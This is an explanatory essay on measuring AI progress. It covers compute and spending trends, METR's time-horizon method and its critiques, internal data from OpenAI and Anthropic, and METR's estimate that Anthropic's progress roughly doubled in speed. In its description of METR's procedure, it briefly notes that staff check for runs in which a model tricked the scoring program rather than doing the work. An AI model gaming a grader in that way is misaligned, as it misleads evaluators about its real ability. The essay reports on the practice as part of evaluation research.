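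The companies that pay for most of the hardware have raised their spending quickly, but more slowly than training costs have grown. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Fortune, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, 2026). These plans add up to as much as $740 billion, 1.8 times the 2025 total. If training costs keep growing 3.5 times a year and total investment 1.8 times, the largest training run's share of that investment will roughly double every year.

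Alphabet and Meta no longer bring in enough cash from their operations to cover their investment (negative free cash flow), according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). They can make up the difference from savings or by borrowing, but only while lenders and shareholders expect a return. The $3 trillion in the title also includes Oracle's commitments, and it covers leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Commitments this long make a sudden stop in spending less likely, but they do not guarantee that spending will keep growing.

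Chip supply is also growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, according to Epoch AI. After allowing for longer runs, the computing power that the largest run uses at any moment has to grow about 3.6 times a year to keep training compute on trend. At these rates, the largest run's share of the world's supply would double about every two years.

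AI companies can take a larger share of the world's AI compute for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the total supply, but that this could not continue once they used most of it. Total production would then have to speed up to sustain their growth, and worldwide investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into a finished unit, limited production in 2025.

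AI companies also have to divide their chips between training and other uses. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would need at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time and needed many of them to serve its users and run experiments.

Power and construction add delays that developers cannot easily remove by spending more. A study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, quoted by Human Progress, found that the leading ones' power needs had doubled every year. On that trend, the largest would need 9 gigawatts in 2030. Today's largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing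 power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be 2.5 times as much computing power after about 14 months, but keeping up with the trend in training runs would require 4.5 times as much. Developers could close the gap by spreading one run across several sites.

### How this differs from Moore's law

Moore's law also depended on rising spending, but the chip industry's research effort doubled only about once a decade, while spending on the largest training runs has doubled about every seven months. Chip research also produced lasting improvements, because once engineers knew how to make a denser chip, they could use the method in every later chip. Most of the growth in training compute brings no such lasting improvement, because a developer that rents twice as many chips this year must pay for all of them again next year just to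 repeat the run.

If budgets and run lengths stayed at their present level, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, doubling every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months. It grew about that slowly in the half century before 2012, when it kept pace with Moore's law. OpenAI attributes the slower growth to limits on the available computing power and on how much researchers were willing to spend. Better methods would still add to effective compute. If they improved at the rate in the 2024 estimate, effective compute would double about every six months on a flat budget, or more slowly if the largest efficiency gains appear only as training runs grow.

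## Benchmark tests of how fast AI capability is growing

Growth in compute does not show how much more models can do, and most capability benchmarks cannot give a doubling time. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a model that scores 60% can never double its score. Models also reach the top of new benchmarks increasingly quickly, and the same score means different things on different tests.

METR's time horizon measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Task length has no upper limit, so this measure avoids the ceiling on benchmark scores. The alternative, a capability index, combines scores from many benchmarks, but its units are harder to interpret than hours of work.

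### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 take a person 1 to 30 seconds. In one, the model must identify which of four files is a shell script (a small program). Another 97 take from one minute to about 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert eight hours each.

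One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes just under an hour, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. A program scores every answer.

METR paid professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, and timed them. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI models. METR collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times for each task as that task's length. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours, which is one doubling away from each. METR estimated the length of tasks for which it had no reliable timing.

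The AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to software that lets it run commands and use tools, and has it attempt each task six times, because a model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Staff also look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

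These runs give a list of passes and failures on tasks of known length. METR fits a logistic curve to them, which falls smoothly from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the model's chance of success, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds. The constant β sets how steeply the odds fall each time tasks get twice as long, and for a given β a more capable model has a higher α. At a 50% chance of success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Solving for t gives the two horizons:

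t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Those two horizons imply an α of about 4.0 and a β of about 0.57. On this curve, a one-minute task has a log₂ t of zero and log odds of 4.0, so GPT-5 should succeed 98% of the time. An eight-hour task (480 minutes), more than three times as long as the 50% horizon, has a log₂ t of 8.9 and log odds of about −1.0, so GPT-5 should succeed 26% of the time.

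METR then gets the doubling time from a straight-line fit against the models' release dates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use those dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

### What a time horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, which is a measure of how hard it is. They don't refer to how long a model spends on the task or the longest it can work. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go.

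A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. All of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if METR's curve captured everything that makes a task hard.

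A long task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

The people METR timed were new to each task, so their times are closer to those of a freelancer or new employee than to those of an experienced employee. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers to make a small set of changes to METR's software. If that ratio held generally, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to about 30 to 90 minutes of work by someone who already knew the software.

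A horizon also does not measure the share of jobs that AI can do. METR's tasks come from a few technical fields and have clear instructions, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score.

Many uses also need a model to succeed much more than half the time. In the original data, 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

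Even the 80% figure is uncertain. Each model's curve has only two constants, so the same slope has to fit both easy and hard tasks. METR acknowledged in a January 2026 note on the method's limitations that if a model improves only on tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the model's 80% horizon can fall. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, which changed the 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

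### METR's results since March 2025

Kwa and colleagues reported results for 13 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months. The growth rate for 2023 to 2025, measured without the shortest tasks, was within 11% of the long-run rate.

Growth in AI capability may have sped up in 2024, and results from later models supported this. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

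By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its progress report for February 2026. In January 2026 METR moved to a new suite of 228 tasks. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new figures were generally within the old confidence intervals. On the new suite, the time horizons of models released since 2023 doubled about every four months.

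Two months later METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less, according to a note by Alexander Barry for METR (2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the recent pace. Barry also warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to curve-fitting choices because the best models could already do most of the tasks.

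The 12-hour estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says the interval was wide because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had mostly estimated, not measured, how long those tasks take humans. When a model passes nearly all the other tasks, its estimated horizon depends on how it does on those few long ones.

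Cotra, who works at METR, still concluded that progress had been faster than expected. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 got halfway to that figure within weeks.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. It had not published time horizons for some other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both limitations also affect the estimated doubling time, because the newest models are at one end of the trend line and strongly influence its slope.

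The update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks. Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The problem with human times remains, because most of them in the new suite are estimates.

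| Date | Tasks | Model | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | 7 months, since 2019 |
| August 2025 | 170 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4.4 months, in 2025 |
| January 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | About 4 months, since 2023 |
| February 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | – |
| November 2026 | Enlarged suite | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | 3.6 months |

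The rates in the table cover overlapping periods, so they are not separate measurements. We can roughly check them using the start and end of the period before the suite ran out of hard tasks. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2, from 2019, could do only tasks that take a programmer about two seconds. Going from two seconds to 12 hours in seven years takes 14.4 doublings, an average of one every 5.8 months. This average is between the long-run and recent rates, as expected if growth sped up.

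It is harder to establish whether the curve is exponential. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date). However, Moss found that four trend shapes fitted the January 2026 data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Other kinds of task

The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, because METR wanted to know how close AI was to automating AI research. METR had covered that subject two weeks earlier in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI that METR could use, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated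 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Models are improving at this work too. METR rated designs produced by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for those produced by models a year earlier. But a few ratings of this kind are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

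The gap probably comes from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

Epoch AI found evidence consistent with this when it looked for a speed-up in four measures of AI progress. The three that had accelerated were mostly about programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML V2, in which models work without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI could have missed a change, however, because it had only about a year of data for this test from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Still, the shortest doubling times come from the kind of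 work that developers have trained models for most heavily.

METR has also estimated horizons from other groups' benchmarks. It found similar exponential trends in several domains, but the horizons differed greatly, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A single figure such as "one working week" therefore cannot describe what a model can do in general.

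The doubling time also varies with the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and got a doubling time even shorter than seven months. They suspected that the reason was the estimates of how long each problem would take someone who already knew the software. These may understate the time for easy problems more than for hard ones, in which case the same AI progress would count as more doublings.

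For some tasks, how long they take people is a poor guide to how hard they are for AI. METR found only a low correlation between the two for questions about videos, and so doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study of labour-market tasks, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, which also found that human time only weakly predicted whether AI would succeed. In such domains, a doubling time for the horizon has little meaning, even if a trend line fits the data well.

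### Whether the tasks are realistic

Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that people read far too much into the graph when they treat it as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Witkin's main objections are that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people.

METR's own figures support much of this. METR typically collected about four human attempts per task, and only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on the original suite's tasks of a minute or more. It had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks in the January 2026 suite and used expert estimates instead. It also found that AI performance dropped substantially when it scored the work as a whole rather than only with automatic tests.

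Kwa and colleagues anticipated the objection about realism and tested it in three ways. They rated the longer tasks on 16 features of "messy" real work, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The analysis of SWE-bench Verified also showed exponential growth. On METR's own software, models did about as well as expected from their horizons, provided that the human times came from contractors.

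This reply depends on the difference between a horizon's length and its growth rate. If every model's horizon on realistic work is a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, the doubling time is the same, but models reach each milestone 3.3 doublings later. That delay is about two years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or one year if it doubles every 3.6 months.

A gap that widens over time would be more serious. If horizons on METR's tasks double every four months while the gap between those tasks and realistic work doubles every 12, then horizons on realistic work double every six months, because 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6. Kwa and colleagues designed their tests to detect large differences in trend, and the tests do not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work that software engineers are paid to do.

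Evidence from real work confirms that there is a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capability index. OpenAI likewise reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite. A single round of tests cannot show whether the gap is growing.

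Defenders of the chart also point out that many other benchmarks show the same exponential pattern. Witkin replied in a discussion at Transformer that these benchmarks share METR's weaknesses. Many rely on guessed human times, their tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. If the benchmarks share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent benchmarks would be. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that models do not see them in training, but developers can still train on similar tasks.

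### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f, the same for every model, and let the data determine its shape:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes. A model needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new curves also predicted results better on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had left out of the fitting.

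The flat stretch covers almost four doublings, and GPT-4-era models passed through it. If ability rose steadily, a model's horizon would grow very quickly through this stretch and then more slowly beyond 30 minutes.

METR's published horizons do not show such a jump, because METR's formula forces the relationship into a straight line. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each model's underlying ability (α) on a suitable scale, the points almost exactly matched METR's horizons. The steady growth on the chart may therefore describe ability better than it describes task length.

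For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch does little to change recent horizons. But it raises doubt about whether the relationship stays straight beyond the 30 hours that the earlier suite covered. Horizons will grow quickly with little improvement in the models if week-long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than day-long ones, and slowly despite large improvements if they are much harder.

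A separate problem is that METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, which made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gave up after six hours would probably have needed longer than that to finish, so averaging only successful attempts makes hard tasks look too short.

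The largest effect came from assuming that all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ from one another. This changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a doubling time of four months would stay between 3.6 and 4.4 months.

The doubling time is robust because most of these errors affect short and long tasks alike. An error that grew with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not test one such possibility, that METR's stronger testers attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times would be too low for long tasks relative to short ones, METR would have underestimated recent models' horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. Other errors could make METR overstate the growth, for example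 if experts guess too high when they estimate the length of week-long tasks.

### Whether a horizon is a failure rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. Suppose a model has the same small chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task requires. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

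p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The 80% horizon would be 0.32 times h and the 99% horizon 0.0145 times h.

For GPT-5 this gives a 99% horizon of two minutes. METR's logistic curve, extended to the same point, gives about 30 seconds. The two formulas give the same 50% horizon by definition, and so the same doubling time for it. But the gap between their 99% horizons is two doublings, or eight months at the recent pace, so their forecasts of when models will be able to do a task of a given length 99% of the time are eight months apart.

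Ord changed position in February 2026, after other analysts fitted curves that allowed the failure rate to vary. These curves suggested that the rate fell as a task went on. Ord concluded that models probably become less likely to fail the further they get into a task, rather than failing at a constant rate.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that time-horizon curves cannot support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a constant half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a constant half-life of eight hours. As task length increases from zero to 30 minutes, the overall success rate falls from 100% to 73%. As it increases from four hours to four and a half, the success rate falls only from 36% to 34%, because models already fail nearly all the hard tasks of that length. The failure rate seems to drop because easy tasks make up a growing share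 of the successes, even though the failure rate for each type stays the same. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If the failure rate is constant, an AI is as likely to succeed in two separate runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. If the failure rate rises during a task, the two one-hour successes are more likely than the single two-hour success, and if it falls, they are less likely. Zhao applied this test to the tens of thousands of runs that METR has published.

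No model showed a clearly falling failure rate. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising rate, as would happen if early mistakes caused later ones. The newer data are less clear. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the results suggested a rising rate for three of the five frontier models with enough data. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed on people, the results didn't suggest a rising rate for any of the ten models.

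The test also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first half of a two-hour task. If longer tasks are harder for AI for reasons other than their length, the same results could appear without any change in the failure rate during a task. METR's data cannot separate these explanations, because each task has only one length. Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several points and running each version many times.

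## Evidence from inside AI companies

METR tests AI on tasks that it chooses in advance and can score. AI companies can also record what happens when their own researchers give AI real work. In 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published some of these records. The records help to check whether AI does as well on real work as benchmarks suggest. They are also evidence of whether AI is speeding up its own development, because much of the work is building the next model.

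### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, has the most detailed figures. The company estimated how often its agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on a computer, finished researchers' tasks without human intervention. The success rates in the table come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two rows show rough time horizons calculated from those rates using METR's formula.

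| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At these success rates, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. On real work, therefore, task length grew at least as fast as in METR's long-run trend, though from a much lower level.

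The slow growth of the 80% horizon is far less certain. The calculation places the two groups of tasks at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draws a curve through those two points, so a horizon of a few minutes is well outside the range of the data. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time six months.

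Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). When length is a poor guide to difficulty, the fitted success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, which puts the 80% horizon far below the 50% horizon.

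Between March and October, OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated to agents. If they learned which tasks agents were good at, the success rate would have risen even if the models hadn't improved. The success rate could also understate the models' improvement, because people who trust agents more may give them harder work.

### The capability index

To compare internal results with benchmarks, researchers need a benchmark estimate for the same models, and METR has not published time horizons for all of them. Epoch AI's capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), offers a way round this. It uses item response theory, a statistical method for placing test-takers and tests on a common scale. In its simplest form, the model is

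ln(p / (1 − p)) = a · (C − D)

Here p is the model's score on a benchmark as a fraction, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers estimate C, D and a together from a large table of scores. A model does not need a score on every benchmark, and when the best models reach the maximum score on older benchmarks, harder ones can replace them.

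The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 points to every model and every benchmark would change no prediction. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, like zero degrees Celsius. A model that scores 150 is not twice as capable as one that scores 75, and the index has no meaningful doubling time. Researchers instead report its growth in points per year, and measure a speed-up by dividing the new yearly gain by the old one.

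According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rose by roughly 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards, a 90% increase in the rate. The change came around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. When Epoch AI tested several curves on data it had left out of the fitting, two separate straight lines did best on the measures that had sped up. This suggests that progress shifted from one steady rate to a faster one rather than speeding up continuously.

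A steady gain in index points can match a constant doubling time in another measure. If the index rises 15.5 points a year while time horizons double every four months, each doubling corresponds to about five points. Analysts use this kind of relationship to estimate a time horizon from an index score.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam made this conversion for OpenAI and Google models and compared the results with the companies' internal data. The Google data come from the model card (a technical summary) for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

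Naam also estimated that the best models available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes that METR's formula gives from the company's published success rates.

The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's results with an estimate for the same models. They imply benchmark horizons of a little over six hours. The larger ratios also include the difference between those models and the best ones on the index.

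Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. It also grew more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. But growth in the 80% horizon is the hardest part of the OpenAI data to estimate, and the 50% horizon shows little sign of a slowdown.

Naam notes the objection that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. Noise in the scores is too small to explain the 33-fold gap, which would take an error of about 26 points. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, was about 7 points wide, and the estimated horizon at the top of that interval is about 2.5 times the horizon at the bottom.

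A rough check without the index gives a similar ratio. METR puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours. In METR's original data, 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which suggests an 80% horizon of about eight hours for GPT-6 Astra, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This comparison assumes that OpenAI's researchers were using models about as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

METR's 80% horizons are less reliable because Moss found tenfold uncertainty in them. If the published horizons are ten times too long, most of the gap comes from how METR extends its curve to 80%, not from AI failing to cope with real work.

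Some research tasks may also be impossible, because the idea doesn't work or the experiment needs data that nobody has. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. Removing that many failures from OpenAI's October figures raises the implied 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes, which would cut Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12. Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

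It is also possible that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. A lead in capability alone would not shrink the ratio, which compares a company's results with its own models' scores. For the ratio to shrink, Anthropic's models would have to do better on real work than their scores predict. Naam could not test this because Anthropic has not published success rates by task length.

Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reported that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The share doubled at least 4.7 times in six months, but it can double less than twice more before reaching 100%.

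### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI progress may speed up if AI does more of the research. METR tested this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

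This access let METR include unreleased models and check whether other inputs, such as compute, had also grown faster. But METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

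METR found that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. The estimated speedup varies with the data and the method.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
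| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower in the data than it was, which would make the later speed-up look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparisons across developers misleading.

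The figure for all developers matters more for lawmakers because it comes closer to describing the whole industry. An industry-wide total can also grow faster when no single company's growth speeds up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies excluding Google's Gemini grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

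It is also unclear whether Anthropic's progress sped up or jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by a return to the old rate. The newer internal models do not fit that pattern, and including them raised an earlier estimate of 1.7 to 1.9.

There may have been both a one-time jump and faster growth. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fit the data quite well. If so, part of last year's gain will not recur, and assuming that progress is now twice as fast as before would overstate future gains.

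AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim concerns well-specified tasks, and METR does not know how far the gains carry over to less clearly defined work. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR's time horizons do not yet show a change of this size. If the horizons kept their past relationship with the index, progress 1.9 times as fast would shorten a doubling time of four months to about two. The doubling time in the November update was 3.6 months. However, Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models, and a line fitted to several years of data is slow to reflect a recent change.

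### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark progress, but called this highly uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence for AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

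Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger boost to researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Let c be the number of doublings of effective compute a year that come from training compute, and m the number that come from better methods. If growth in compute stays the same and the total rate doubles, methods must improve k times as fast:

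2 · (c + m) = c + k · m, so k = 2 + c/m

Cotra puts k at about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to methods supplying between one and two times as many doublings as compute does. The doubling times used for effective compute in Section 3 would make k about 3.6.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra takes k to be 2 to 3, which requires a 4- to 9-fold increase in labour. Because each further improvement is harder to find, sustaining the faster pace requires perhaps a 10-fold increase, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work every day.

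Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as 12-fold in informal polls on Slack. This agrees with Cotra's calculation, but METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

Evidence from OpenAI points to a smaller effect. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would have given up 40% of the team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply labour about 1.7-fold. Under Cotra's assumptions, this speeds up overall progress by 15% to 19%.

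*My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, similarly estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. If progress at Anthropic were twice as fast, either AI would be helping its researchers several times more than these estimates suggest, or something else would have contributed much of the gain.

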